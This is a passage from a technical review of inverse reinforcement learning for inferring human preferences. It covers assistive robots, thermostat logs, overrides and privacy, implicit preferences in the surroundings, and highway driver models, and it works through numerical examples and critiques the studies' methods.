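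A user of an assistive robot may be unable or unwilling to do that. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, therefore propose Observational Repeated IRL, which learns only from watching. They also drop the assumption that the robot knows how much each task matters to the person. The reward weights in task i become

wᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ.

The robot knows Rᵢ, which defines success in the task, but has to infer θ and kᵢ, where kᵢ is how much that success matters to this person. If a therapist recommends neck exercises, for example, Rᵢ rewards completing them and kᵢ measures how much the person cares about the advice.

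In the heated room, let Rᵢ be 1 for raising the heat when there are guests and 0 on ordinary evenings. The reward for raising the heat is then 2θ − 1 + k with guests and 2θ − 1 without. Suppose the occupant raises it on nine guest evenings out of ten. With β = 1, odds of nine to one mean a reward of log 9, or 2.20, so 2θ + k = 3.20. This would fit an occupant who values a degree at €1.60 and doesn't care about the guests, but also one who heats the room only for the guests. The five ordinary evenings, where k plays no part, gave θ = 1.19, so k = 0.81.

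A person who always receives some advice has no ordinary evenings, but a change of advice can do the same job. Suppose two exercise sessions revealed a person's combined weights exactly:

| | Standing | Neck exercises | Wrist exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined weights after neck advice | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Combined weights after wrist advice | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasting preferences, θ | 2 | 1 | −1 |

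Neck advice affects only the weight on neck exercises, so the −1 for wrist exercises in the first row must reflect the person's own dislike. Likewise, the 1 for neck exercises in the second row reflects their own liking. The neck advice therefore added 3 and the wrist advice added 1. Two sessions with the same advice would not have separated liking from compliance.

Real sessions give only a rough idea of the combined weights. Woodworth and colleagues estimate everything together with a maximum-margin method, replacing the single list of weights in the earlier constraints with θ + kᵢRᵢ. The program has to

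minimise ‖θ‖² + B‖k − d‖² + C × (sum of the slacks),

where k is the list of all the kᵢ. The second term pulls each kᵢ towards a positive constant d, on the assumption that people usually want to complete the task they are doing.

This term matters most when the tasks vary too little. Suppose the robot has seen only neck advice and knows that the combined neck weight is 4. With B = 1 and d = 1, the penalty is smallest when the lasting preference is 1.5 and the task weight is 2.5. Raising d to 3 changes these values to 0.5 and 3.5. The engineer's choice of d therefore determines how much of the same behaviour counts as lasting preference.

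*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) links tasks through a prior that describes how closely they are related, without requiring a common term. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) reverses the arrangement of Woodworth and colleagues by having several people do one task. Its method learns a shared task reward plus a separate reward for each strategy. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, also uses the additive form, adding a reward for preferred force, speed and number of contacts to the task reward. But it gives the robot those preferences, so it does not test whether a robot could infer them.

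### A week of exercises with a robot

Woodworth and colleagues tried their method on four people aged 20 to 24, three women and one man. Most were students who spent much of the day sitting at a computer, and none reported a health condition that would affect the exercises. They attended about two sessions a day from Monday to Friday of one week. In each session, a robot with a height-adjustable screen greeted them, displayed a therapist's advice and let them choose among 16 exercises intended to prevent repetitive strain injury. There were two exercises for each of eight parts of the body, one done standing and the other sitting or lying down.

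The therapist had written six sets of advice for different problems, such as poor neck posture, and the researchers randomly chose which set each person saw each day. Participants could ignore the advice and exercise for as long as they liked, although the robot offered a break after five minutes and ended the session once it had passed ten. Nobody else was in the room, and nobody corrected the robot's predictions. For every exercise, the program received the muscle group, the duration and whether it was done standing.

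To test prediction, the researchers gave the program a person's first n sessions and compared its forecast for the next one with what the person did. They scored only the timing, because it was the only continuous measure. The error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns. This is the study's best evidence that the program learned something lasting about each person, but it only weakly supports the split between θ and k. A program could predict someone's usual session length without separating advice from preference, and the researchers report no comparison with a simple average of earlier sessions. The ten-minute limit may also have made the timing easier to predict.

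The study also reports that the estimate of θ converged quickly, barely changing after six iterations. These iterations are computational steps on data already collected, so they don't show how long a robot would have to watch someone. The researchers measured convergence as the distance from the algorithm's final estimate, so an algorithm that settled quickly on the wrong preferences would score just as well.

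The researchers had no true preferences to compare with the program's inferences, and considered them infeasible to obtain. The program inferred, for example, that one person liked to stand and favoured back exercises. That may be correct, but the researchers could check only whether such inferences helped to predict behaviour.

A preference inferred in this way may be a difficulty instead. In the thesis *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, Woodworth (2020) points out that someone who cannot lift an arm above the shoulder behaves like someone who prefers not to. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next exercise, but a therapist would want to know about it. Woodworth suggests that the robot could explain why the movement is important and ask the person to try it, since someone who still doesn't do it probably can't.

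Researchers can check more directly whether preferences carry over to new tasks if they label the preferences in advance. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a program learned to recognise preferences from labelled demonstrations of some tasks, then assigned labels to demonstrations of other tasks. Its labels were correct 96.4% of the time in simulation. A robot trained on them followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than with ordinary retraining. But the program chose from a fixed list of preferences, most with only two options, and the new demonstrations had to contain the relevant behaviour.

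### Learning both while carrying an object

Van der Spaa and colleagues combined goal inference with preference learning in a robot arm that helps a person move a clothes hanger. The hanger can go on a low peg or at either of two places on a higher rail. The robot knows these three places but not which one the person has in mind. It also has to learn the order in which the person likes to move the hanger across, lower it and rotate it.

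The robot keeps a separate reward function for the person, in which the features depend on the intended destination. A preference learned on the way to one support can therefore carry over to another. The system works in a cycle:

1. From its current estimate of the person's reward function, the robot computes how they would probably act for each destination.
2. After each of the person's actions, it updates the probability of each destination, assuming a 95% chance that the intention has stayed the same.
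3. It chooses its own action by averaging over the destinations. It loses 1 point for an action that the person resists or that achieves nothing, and 0.33 for staying passive when it could have helped.
4. When the hanger reaches a support, the robot takes that support as the intention and makes one maximum entropy update to the person's reward weights.

The penalties make the robot wait where the person could go either way, then help once the destination is clearer. Before each update, the program removes any loops from the recorded path, because otherwise a person who had to undo the robot's mistake would seem to like the detour.

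In the user study, 24 people aged 19 to 77 moved the hanger nine times with this system and nine times with a simpler one, and half of them used the simpler one first. The simpler system, the Imitator, repeated whatever the person had last done at the same point after leaving the same support. Each participant chose a way of moving the hanger beforehand and tried to keep to it, so the researchers, unlike Woodworth and colleagues, knew the intended preference. Participants chose nine different ways in total.

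The learning system took no more wrong actions than the Imitator over the nine moves, and it took more correct actions in most of them. The Imitator did better on the third move, which repeated the first exactly. The researchers also compared a plain maximum entropy learner that had no separate model of the person. It generally chose fewer correct actions, but it never worked with the participants. The researchers replayed recorded movements and computed what it would have done.

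Participants found the task easier with the learning system (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported their intentions better (p = 0.007). They also rated it higher for understanding their preferences (p = 0.035), for trust (p = 0.031) and for their own performance (p = 0.036). Differences in comfort, perceived learning speed and physical demand were not significant. The force measurements did not show less effort either, since people generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, even if its actions were right. Many found the robot's straight-line movements unnatural. The ratings are encouraging but not conclusive, because participants answered twelve questions and the tests were one-tailed. The strictest common correction for twelve questions would require p to be below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that threshold.

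The robot also mistook a physical difficulty for a preference. On the fourth move, participants found it hard to follow the direct path from the peg to one end of the rail, so they went through another point first. The program treated this detour as a preference and partly unlearned what it had correctly inferred.

### When the task is mistaken or the goal changes

Observational Repeated IRL assumes that the robot can tell which task the person is doing. If the heating controller observes only the ten guest evenings and treats them as ordinary ones, it will attribute all the warmth to the occupant's own preference and estimate θ as 1.60 instead of 1.19. If the price then triples, the controller will calculate the value of raising the heat as 2 × 1.60 − 3, or 0.20, when its value to the occupant alone is about −0.6. It will therefore heat the room at a price the occupant would not pay. If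 it instead mistakes ordinary evenings for guest evenings, it will attribute the occupant's own liking for warmth to guests who weren't there, and leave the room too cold.

Woodworth and colleagues suggest grouping similar behaviour when nobody has labelled the tasks. This would help if guest evenings differed from ordinary ones in a way the controller can observe, such as the number of people in the room. If the thermostat setting is the only difference, the controller has no independent evidence of a separate task.

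A change of goal midway creates a related problem. On the eighth move with the hanger, participants set off from the peg and then turned back. The robot handled the change during the move because its probabilities allowed for a new destination. But when the program learned from the move afterwards, it assumed participants had intended to reach the final support throughout the trip, so it treated the outward half as a strange way of returning to the peg. As a result, its estimates of their preferences became noticeably worse.

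A better way to update would be to first find where the goal changed, then interpret each part of the movement separately. Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by showing another 16 people a complete path and asking what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model correlated with their answers at 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. Once a trip is over, a robot can likewise use later movements to reinterpret earlier ones.

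During the task, the robot also has to decide which past actions remain useful. Chopping vegetables, for example, could be for a salad or a stew. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that keeps several possible selections of the person's past actions and checks each against known ways of making the recipes. When none fits any recipe, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then looks for earlier actions that also fit a new recipe, starting with those that many recipes share.

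The researchers simulated all 870 possible switches among 30 recipes. Their method recognised the new recipe sooner than a filter that relied on recent actions, and it needed fewer extra steps to finish the meal. It kept this advantage when the simulated cook made a mistake on 10% of steps. But each cook changed recipe only once, and the trial with a physical robot involved a single person, one of the researchers. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals, which is feasible for 30 recipes but harder for all the reasons a household might turn up the heat.

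## Observing people during ordinary use

In vivo observation means recording people in the real setting while they use a system for their own purposes. A home heating controller, for example, has to learn from someone who is only trying to spend a comfortable evening, whereas the people who moved clothes hangers or followed a therapist's exercises knew they were in a study. In a laboratory demonstration, a real person acts to show the machine something. A simulation replaces the person, the setting or both with a computer model.

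*Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world* (Carsten, Kircher and Jamson, 2013) describes three kinds of study. In a controlled study, participants drive a set route for minutes or hours, sometimes with an observer beside them. In a field operational test, they drive wherever they like for weeks or months, usually first without an assistance system and then with it. A naturalistic study records everyday trips with unobtrusive equipment and no experimental control (Yannis, *Special Issue on Naturalistic Driving Research*). Only this kind is fully in vivo. Field tests come close, but McLaughlin, Hankey and Dingus point out that participants are driving a new car that isn't theirs, and that some may drive it only in summer.

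One advantage of observing ordinary use is that people don't have to teach the system. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that someone busy with a task cannot also give a robot constant feedback, and that expecting it frustrates people. Their participants made pizzas with a robot and could press buttons to give it feedback. The program also treated each step of a person's work as a choice that revealed their preferences. Combining the two sources improved the estimates in simulations, and the trials with people showed a similar trend. In a thesis on assistive robots, Newman (2024) makes the related argument that these robots can learn from naturally occurring behaviour during a task.

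The pizza study took place in a laboratory, so its participants' choices lacked the real consequences of choices at home. Records of ordinary use capture choices that have those consequences, and they can cover many people. The European UDRIVE project recorded 192 car drivers, 48 truck drivers and 47 motorcyclists, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

People can't be observed using a system before it exists. For this stage, *Context-Aware Design of Cyber-Physical Human Systems (CPHS)* (Mukhopadhyay, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes combining virtual-reality experiments with records from similar buildings already in use. One limitation of the experiments is that people in a virtual room don't get cold or pay for the heating.

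### From a sensor log to a list of choices

A sensor log contains only times and readings, so researchers must derive from it the states, actions and alternative actions that IRL requires. Kane and Sharma (2019) show how much work this takes in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which analyses data from 27,764 smart thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their records.

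Even finding the decisions is difficult, because each thermostat stored only its average setting over each five-minute interval. If the occupant of the heated room turns the thermostat from 19 °C to 21 °C one minute into an interval, the log contains 20.6 °C, a setting nobody chose. Kane and Sharma assumed that every change came halfway through the interval and calculated the new setting from the average. In this example, that gives 22.2 °C, which rounds to 22 °C, a degree too high. The next reading would show the correct setting, unless the occupant had changed it again.

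People may also need several attempts to find a comfortable temperature. In homes with one occupant, more than half of the manual changes replaced a setting the occupant had chosen earlier. A program that treats each attempt as a separate decision may infer that someone wanted 23 °C at 7:00 and 21 °C at 7:10.

Leaving the heat alone is even harder to count, because nothing happens. Suppose the controller checks the thermostat every five minutes for four hours and treats each reading as a new choice. On the four evenings when the occupant raised the heat, they did so after an hour, so each of those evenings adds 12 readings of "leave". The fifth evening adds 48. With 4 raises and 96 leaves, the Boltzmann rule gives θ = −1.09, so the occupant appears to dislike warmth even though they turned up the heat on four evenings out of five. Counting one decision per evening avoids this error, but it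 assumes that the engineer knows how often the occupant thinks about the heating.

The program also needs a list of available actions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that many kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence if the program treats them as choices from a set of options. They warn that when nobody has stated the options, the program may assume the wrong ones. Suppose the occupant's θ is 1, and they own a blanket that is worth one degree and costs nothing to use. The reward is 1 for raising the heat, 1 for using the blanket and 0 for doing neither, so they raise the heat on 42% of evenings, compared with 73% without the blanket. A controller that doesn't know about the blanket infers θ = 0.34.

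The machine can also limit people's options. *Genie* (2016), a study of office thermostats, found that the heavily used ones all allowed changes of more than 1 °F (0.6 °C) either way, with an average of 7.3 °F (4.1 °C). Where a thermostat allows a change of only a degree, people may leave it alone because adjusting it makes so little difference.

Choosing features means deciding which circumstances the person might have been responding to. *CityLearn v2* cites a case study in which seven of 20 occupants raised the thermostat setting at times that did not correlate with any environmental variable, such as indoor or outdoor temperature. They may have been ill, or have just sat down after an hour of housework, but a thermostat doesn't measure either. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list finances, education and social connections among the influences on how people use buildings, and note that many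 models omit some or all of this context.

The log may not even show who acted. In one office in the *Genie* study, two people with conflicting wishes changed the temperature several times a day. If two such people shared the heated room and each got their way on half the evenings, a program designed for a single occupant would infer θ = 0.5, the value for someone who doesn't care whether the heat goes up, even though both care a great deal. Kane and Sharma reduced this problem by focusing on homes with one reported occupant, which left about 5% of the thermostats.

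What the person could perceive also matters. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. One office worker in the *Genie* study hadn't known that pressing a button would turn on the air conditioning at weekends, so their earlier warm weekends were not evidence that they liked the heat. In the heated room, an occupant who learns the energy price only when the bill arrives cannot have taken it into account each evening. Someone who notices everything can still misunderstand how the thermostat works, and the model of the person must then be changed to account for that misunderstanding.

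Freedman and colleagues used small simulated worlds to test what happens when a robot has the wrong list of the options a person could choose from. The median loss of performance was zero, because the robot usually arrived at an equally good plan, but occasionally the loss was large. In the worst case, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

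### Counting an empty house as a choice

A common gap in the record is whether anyone was at home. Suppose the occupant's θ is 1, so they raise the heat on 73.1% of the evenings they spend at home, but they are out on three evenings in ten. The controller counts those evenings as "leave". The recorded raise rate is then

0.7 × 0.731 = 0.512.

Under the Boltzmann rule, 2θ − 1 equals the logarithm of the odds of raising the heat, which is log(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05. The controller therefore infers θ = 0.52, roughly half the true value. Recording more evenings makes it more confident in this wrong estimate. If the price of the extra heat rises to €1.50, raising the heat is still worth 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the occupant, but the controller calculates 2 × 0.52 − 1.5 = −0.46 and leaves the room cold.

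A motion sensor can help, though these sensors often miss people. Kane and Sharma cite detection rates of 33% when someone is there and 3% when no one is. If the controller takes one sensor reading each evening and uses only the evenings with a detection, the occupant will have been at home on 96% of the evenings it uses, and the inferred θ rises to 0.93. However, the controller then discards about three-quarters of its data.

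However, this correction assumes that the sensor is equally likely to detect the occupant whatever they do. A sensor built into the thermostat will detect anyone who walks over to raise the heat. The controller then keeps every evening when the occupant raised the heat but loses two-thirds of the evenings when they stayed in and left it alone. It infers θ = 1.49, which is about as far off as the uncorrected estimate, but in the opposite direction.

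Kane and Sharma instead filled short gaps between detections, assuming the person had stayed at home. Filling gaps of up to 30 minutes increased the number of usable small changes (1–2 °F) from about 4,000 to 7,000. A two-hour limit gave about 10,000, but it would also count someone who went out for most of two hours as at home. They had no independent record of who was at home, so they chose 30 minutes as a compromise.

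### Overrides and silence

Many robot controllers treat a push on the arm as a disturbance. They resist it or give way, then return to the original plan. In the lecture slides *Sources of human feedback*, Bajcsy treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The robot estimates the path the person wanted and changes its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path),

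where α sets the size of the change. It then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so the person should not have to keep pushing.

Switching a machine off can be evidence in the same way. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two trajectories, one where the robot stops where it is and one where it continues as planned. By the same reasoning, a person who could have pressed the off button but didn't has chosen the robot's plan.

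Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, train a self-driving car using both when a human expert intervenes and when the expert doesn't. While the expert lets the car drive, their program labels its actions good enough. When the expert takes over, the program labels the actions just before the takeover bad and learns to imitate the recovery. The car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Biyik argue that existing methods waste information by ignoring how and when people intervene.

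Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert intervenes as soon as the car's behaviour stops being good enough. That may be reasonable for someone supervising a car, but not for someone reading in an armchair. Even attentive people make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with some experience operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot learning three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their actions were better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections. An override may therefore be better evidence that something was wrong than of what the person wanted instead.

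A further difficulty is that a heating controller's actions determine which choices the occupant faces. If it preheats the room to 21 °C every evening, the occupant never chooses whether to raise the heat from 19 °C, only whether to leave the room warm or turn it down. Suppose turning it down gives up the two degrees and saves the euro. An attentive occupant would then leave it warm on 73.1% of evenings if θ = 1 and on 26.9% if θ = 0. Each evening without an override multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 1 by e. Ten such evenings raise even odds to about 22,000 to 1.

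Now suppose the occupant thinks about the thermostat on only one evening in five. The probability of no override is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.946 if θ = 1, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.854 if θ = 0. The same ten evenings raise the odds to less than 3 to 1. The controller's record is the same whether the occupant is satisfied or inattentive, so it cannot distinguish the two. An occupant who had given up, for example because the controller had cancelled their earlier changes, would also leave the same record.

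As a controller gets better at meeting people's preferences, it receives less new evidence about them. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) reports that a heating and cooling system that learned from occupants' feedback needed few overrides. It still performed reasonably without occupancy data by relying on past feedback. Occupants benefit from fewer overrides, but the system then has less information if preferences change, and an empty room produces no overrides either. The controller could occasionally leave the room at 19 °C to see whether anyone overrides the setting, but the occupant would then be cold at the start of the evening.

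### People who adapt to the machine or to being watched

People learn how a machine responds and adjust their behaviour to get what they want from it. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) analyse a form of assistance in which the user's input affects only the robot's estimate of their goal, and the robot acts on that estimate. They compare this to controlling a car's speed using only the cruise control.

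If the walking aid in the corridor works this way and assumes a fixed goal, a user who has taken 20 steps to the left must take 20 to the right to return the odds to even. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding 1 for a step to the left or subtracting 1 for a step to the right. With k = 0.5, the logarithm levels off at 2 as the user keeps stepping left, and one step to the right then returns the odds to even.

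Users who have noticed such a delay may push harder, and a program that learns from their movements could wrongly infer a strong preference from the extra force. The same can happen in the heated room if the controller moves only halfway towards each new setting, because the occupant may learn to ask for 23 °C to get 21 °C.

Assistance can also prevent people from showing what they want. In a simplified model of movement through open space, Aronson and Short prove that once the robot is within the area spanned by the goals on its list, it stays there. If the list contains only the kitchen and the bathroom, at opposite ends of a straight corridor, the user cannot get the aid to enter a study halfway along. We therefore can't infer from the lack of visits to the study whether the user would like to go there.

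Knowing that someone is watching may change behaviour too, though the evidence is mixed. Carsten and colleagues cite one study in which drivers went about 2 km/h slower, and accelerated and cornered more gently, with an experimenter in the car. Two others, one of moped riders and one of car drivers, found no change. Some participants have broken traffic laws while knowing that equipment was recording them. Because researchers have to obtain consent, they can't easily find out how the same people drive when they don't know about the recording. If a driver does slow down for an observer, IRL will overestimate how cautious they are when alone.

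### What the record reveals about private life

A thermostat log detailed enough for IRL can also show when the house is empty and when its occupants go to bed. Keeping the sensor readings secret does not fully protect their privacy, because the machine's actions depend on those readings. *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023) considers a system that processes its sensor data locally and sends only its chosen actions to a remote server. Someone spying on the server could still use those actions to infer what the person was doing.

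They measure the leak by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the controller's action reduces uncertainty about the person's state. Suppose the occupant is home seven evenings in ten. If the controller heats the room on exactly those evenings, each action reveals 0.88 bits, which is all the information there is about whether the occupant was home. If it heats the room every evening, its actions reveal nothing, but the occupant spends €3 every ten evenings on heating an empty room.

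Taherisadr and colleagues reduce the controller's reward when the privacy leak exceeds a limit they adapt to each person. In a simulated smart home, this reduced the leak by 23% on average and made the system 43% more useful to the person than one that protected privacy by randomisation. In *PAPER-HILT*, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2024) tested another adaptive method in a simulated home and a virtual-reality classroom. It improved privacy by 31% on average but reduced the system's usefulness by 24%. These figures describe how well the systems served people and don't measure how accurately they could infer preferences.

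Suppose a privacy filter in the heated room reverses a random quarter of the records, so that nobody can be sure what the occupant did on any particular evening. With θ = 1, the recorded raise rate falls from 0.731 to 0.616, and a controller that doesn't account for the filter infers θ = 0.74. A controller given the reversal rate can correct for the filter, but it needs nearly five times as many evenings to estimate the raise rate as precisely as it would without the filter. A record that long may reveal more about the occupant's routine, which would undo some of the protection.

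### Preferences in the state of the surroundings

A machine can learn something about people without watching them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that someone often crosses, that person has probably taken care not to break it.

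Their method adapts maximum causal entropy IRL to a record that contains only the final state. The program adds up the probabilities of all the ways the person could have produced it:

P(present state | w) = the sum of P(τ | w) over every past trajectory τ that ends in the present state.

It then looks for the weights w that make this probability largest. Suppose a careless person would break the vase on one crossing in ten. The vase would survive 20 crossings with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so an intact vase is about eight times as likely if the person always avoids it. If nobody walks near the vase, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the robot broke a vase for this reason. When the robot did not know where the person had started, it avoided the vase, because it considered routes on which the person might have broken it.

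Other tests involved tasks the robot might take over. When the robot found two apples in a basket that had started out empty, it inferred that the person wanted apples and picked more. In another room, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that the person wanted the train to keep running, and put in the remaining battery. Two methods that penalised side effects did this only when the robot's instructions also rewarded a running train. But Shah and colleagues' program also inferred that the person disliked batteries, because that explained the missing battery almost as well.

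The inference depends on how long the program assumes the person has been active. Two apples after a few minutes suggest that someone wants apples, whereas two after a whole day suggest that they hardly care. All the tests used small simulated grids, hand-chosen features and a complete model of how each world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both the features and the world model with learned models that simulate the person's actions backwards in time. The resulting program reproduced a skill in a simulated robot from a single state, but that state came from an agent that already performed the skill optimally.

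Evidence from a household is much less clear. Thick curtains and a draught excluder suggest that somebody has thought about heating, but that person could love warmth or hate paying for heating.

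## Results from real roads and buildings

Researchers have applied these methods to everyday traffic and occupied buildings, but have tested them mostly offline, where a program predicts behaviour that has already been recorded and its mistakes affect nobody. A machine that acts on its estimate faces a harder test, because its actions change what happens next and the person can object to them. The road studies below use IRL. The building studies also learn from behaviour, but they predict what people will do or say they want without inferring a reward function.

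### A reward function for each driver

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a separate reward function for each of 100 drivers on US Highway 101, half of whom changed lanes. They selected the drivers from nearly 3,000 vehicles that cameras recorded on a 640-metre stretch during the morning rush, from 7:50 to 8:05. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds.

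Their method assumes that a driver chooses which lane to be in and what speed to reach. The program draws a smooth five-second path for each combination of up to three lanes and eleven speeds, so the sum Z(w) in maximum entropy IRL has about 30 terms. To find the features of each path, the program simulates it in the recorded traffic. The other cars repeat their recorded movements but brake if the path leaves them too little room.

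The features cover four concerns:

- **Progress:** the car's speed.
- **Comfort:** forward and sideways acceleration, and jerk, which measures how abruptly the forward acceleration changes.
- **Risk:** collisions, and closeness to the vehicles in front and behind. Closeness is exp(−time gap), so it is 0.37 at a gap of one second and 0.14 at two.
- **Courtesy:** how hard the other drivers would have to brake.

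The program learned every weight except the one on collisions, which the researchers fixed at −10. Most drivers put a high weight on keeping clear of the vehicles around them, but they differed on speed, comfort and courtesy. For one driver who valued speed over comfort, the program gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. The recorded movements were too noisy to compare with the smooth candidates, so the researchers replaced each recording with a smooth curve before fitting. This smoothing is a reason for some caution about the comfort weights.

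To test the reward functions, Huang and colleagues cut each drive into 50 five-second pieces, fitted the weights to 35 of them and predicted the other 15. They took the three most probable paths and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's real position. The average error was 2.07 m with the driver's own reward function and 2.68 m with a single reward function fitted to 20 drivers. The error was 4.50 m with a pair of standard traffic formulas, one for following and one for changing lanes, and 4.99 m when assuming constant velocity.

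The comparison with the formulas is uneven because each formula produced only one path, while the reward functions had three tries. Personal reward functions may have done better than shared ones partly because the test pieces overlapped with the pieces used to fit them. Fifty pieces of five seconds add up to 250 seconds, so pieces cut from a one-minute drive must overlap. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring pieces share nearly four of their five seconds. The researchers chose the test pieces at random, so most of each test piece had usually been used already to fit that driver's weights. The study also can't show whether a driver would have the same weights the next day, which would be necessary for the weights to represent a lasting preference.

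Personal reward functions were also more sensitive than the shared one to errors in predicting other cars. When the program had to forecast the surrounding traffic instead of replaying it, the average error with personal reward functions rose to 2.32 m, while the error with the shared one hardly changed, at 2.72 m. A car on the road always has to forecast traffic, so it would lose some of the benefit of using a personal reward function.

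A driver's preferences may also depend on whether the car in front is self-driving. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He used 20-second recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They found 264 episodes of at least 15 seconds in which a person followed one of these cars, and 1,376 in which a person followed another human driver. When they fitted a standard car-following formula to each episode, the desired time gap and the maximum acceleration differed significantly between the two groups. A reward function learned from people following human drivers may therefore need correcting as self-driving cars become more common.

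Wen and colleagues studied drivers following a self-driving car and learned one reward function for calmer drivers and another for more aggressive ones. The inputs were speed, the driver's acceleration, the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. On test episodes, their IRL method predicted the gap with an error of about 20% for calmer drivers and 21% for aggressive ones, while the formula's errors were 27% and 26%. Adversarial IRL did worse than the formula, at 33% and 29%, so IRL does not guarantee a better prediction. The researchers kept the version of each learned model that did best on the test episodes, which makes all the learned models look somewhat better than they would on new drivers.

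### Why a close fit can still predict a crash

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) first checked whether a model chose the right manoeuvre, and only then how it carried it out. They did this because an average error in metres does not show whether a simulated driver passed a truck or hit it.

Their data came from drones above German motorways, which kept each vehicle in view for about 14 seconds on average. The drivers did not know they were being recorded, which removes one source of bias in field records. From 57 recordings, the researchers took all 5,581 cases in which a driver made a single lane change to the left. They then rebuilt an IRL driver model that Sadigh and colleagues had used in a controller for self-driving cars. The model has four features: difference from the driver's desired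 speed, position in the lane, closeness to the edge of the road and closeness to other vehicles.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted separate weights to each lane change and put a simulated driver with those weights into the same scene. This should have been easy. The simulated driver faced the very situation that had supplied its weights, and it had exact knowledge of how the other vehicles would move. The fitting worked for 3,279 lane changes, with these results:

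| What the simulated driver did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

For the other 2,302 lane changes, the program found no usable weights. If those count as failures, the model reproduced the manoeuvre in fewer than a quarter of cases. Even the successful lane changes were unlike human ones. As they crossed into the next lane, the simulated drivers were typically about 2 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed, while the people had left about 5 seconds.

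Many of the collisions happened because the model measured danger by the distance to other vehicles without accounting for their speed. Moving into a gap in the left lane therefore counted as dangerous even if everyone there was travelling at the same speed. The drivers had moved into such gaps anyway, and the program could fit this behaviour only by inferring that they cared little about collisions.

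A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose closeness to other vehicles is 0.2 in the right lane, 0.5 in the left lane and 1 on impact, and changing lanes brings no immediate gain. If the weight on closeness is 10, staying in the right lane scores 3 points more than changing, and the Boltzmann choice rule gives the recorded lane change a probability of only 0.05. If the weight is 1, staying scores only 0.3 more and the probability rises to 0.43, so the program chooses the lower weight. But staying in the right lane still scores higher, so a simulated driver that always takes the best action stays behind the truck. Suppose braking in time lowers the score by 1 point. Avoiding the impact raises it by 8 points at the higher weight but by only 0.8 at the lower one, so the simulated driver doesn't brake.

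The model also covered only the next fifth of a second, during which a car at the average recorded speed travels about six metres. A driver who joins a slow queue in the left lane to get past a distant truck gains nothing in that time, so no set of weights in the model could make the manoeuvre worthwhile.

Fitting did not expose these faults because it is an easier test than driving. The program measured how well the weights explained each fifth of a second of the recorded path, compared with small departures from it, and it started every step from the person's actual position. A simulated driver starts from the recorded position only once. After that, it continues from wherever its own earlier choices have taken it, which can be a situation the person never entered.

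Distance errors hide some of the same faults. Lanes on the Californian highway were 3.66 m wide, so a prediction that puts a car in the wrong lane but is otherwise correct is off by 3.66 m. A prediction with the right lane but a speed that is wrong by 1 m/s is off by 5 m after five seconds, so it gets a worse score. If a driver passed another car with 80 cm to spare, a sideways error of 1 m could mean a crash. Taking the closest of three predictions, as Huang and colleagues did, can hide a wrong manoeuvre completely, because the most probable path may be in the wrong lane while another is nearly perfect.

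The 40% success rate may not hold for IRL on the road in general, because Siebinga and colleagues tested only one model, with four features, a very short view ahead and a single lane change to learn from. They expect more recordings to help only slightly, because the features would still be wrong, and they recommend measures based on time to collision. Huang and colleagues used time gaps and looked five seconds ahead, but they scored only distances, so their results don't establish how often their model would choose the right manoeuvre. Safety constraints could stop a real car from acting on a predicted collision, but they would not reveal what its driver wanted instead.

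### Cruise control that learns a following distance

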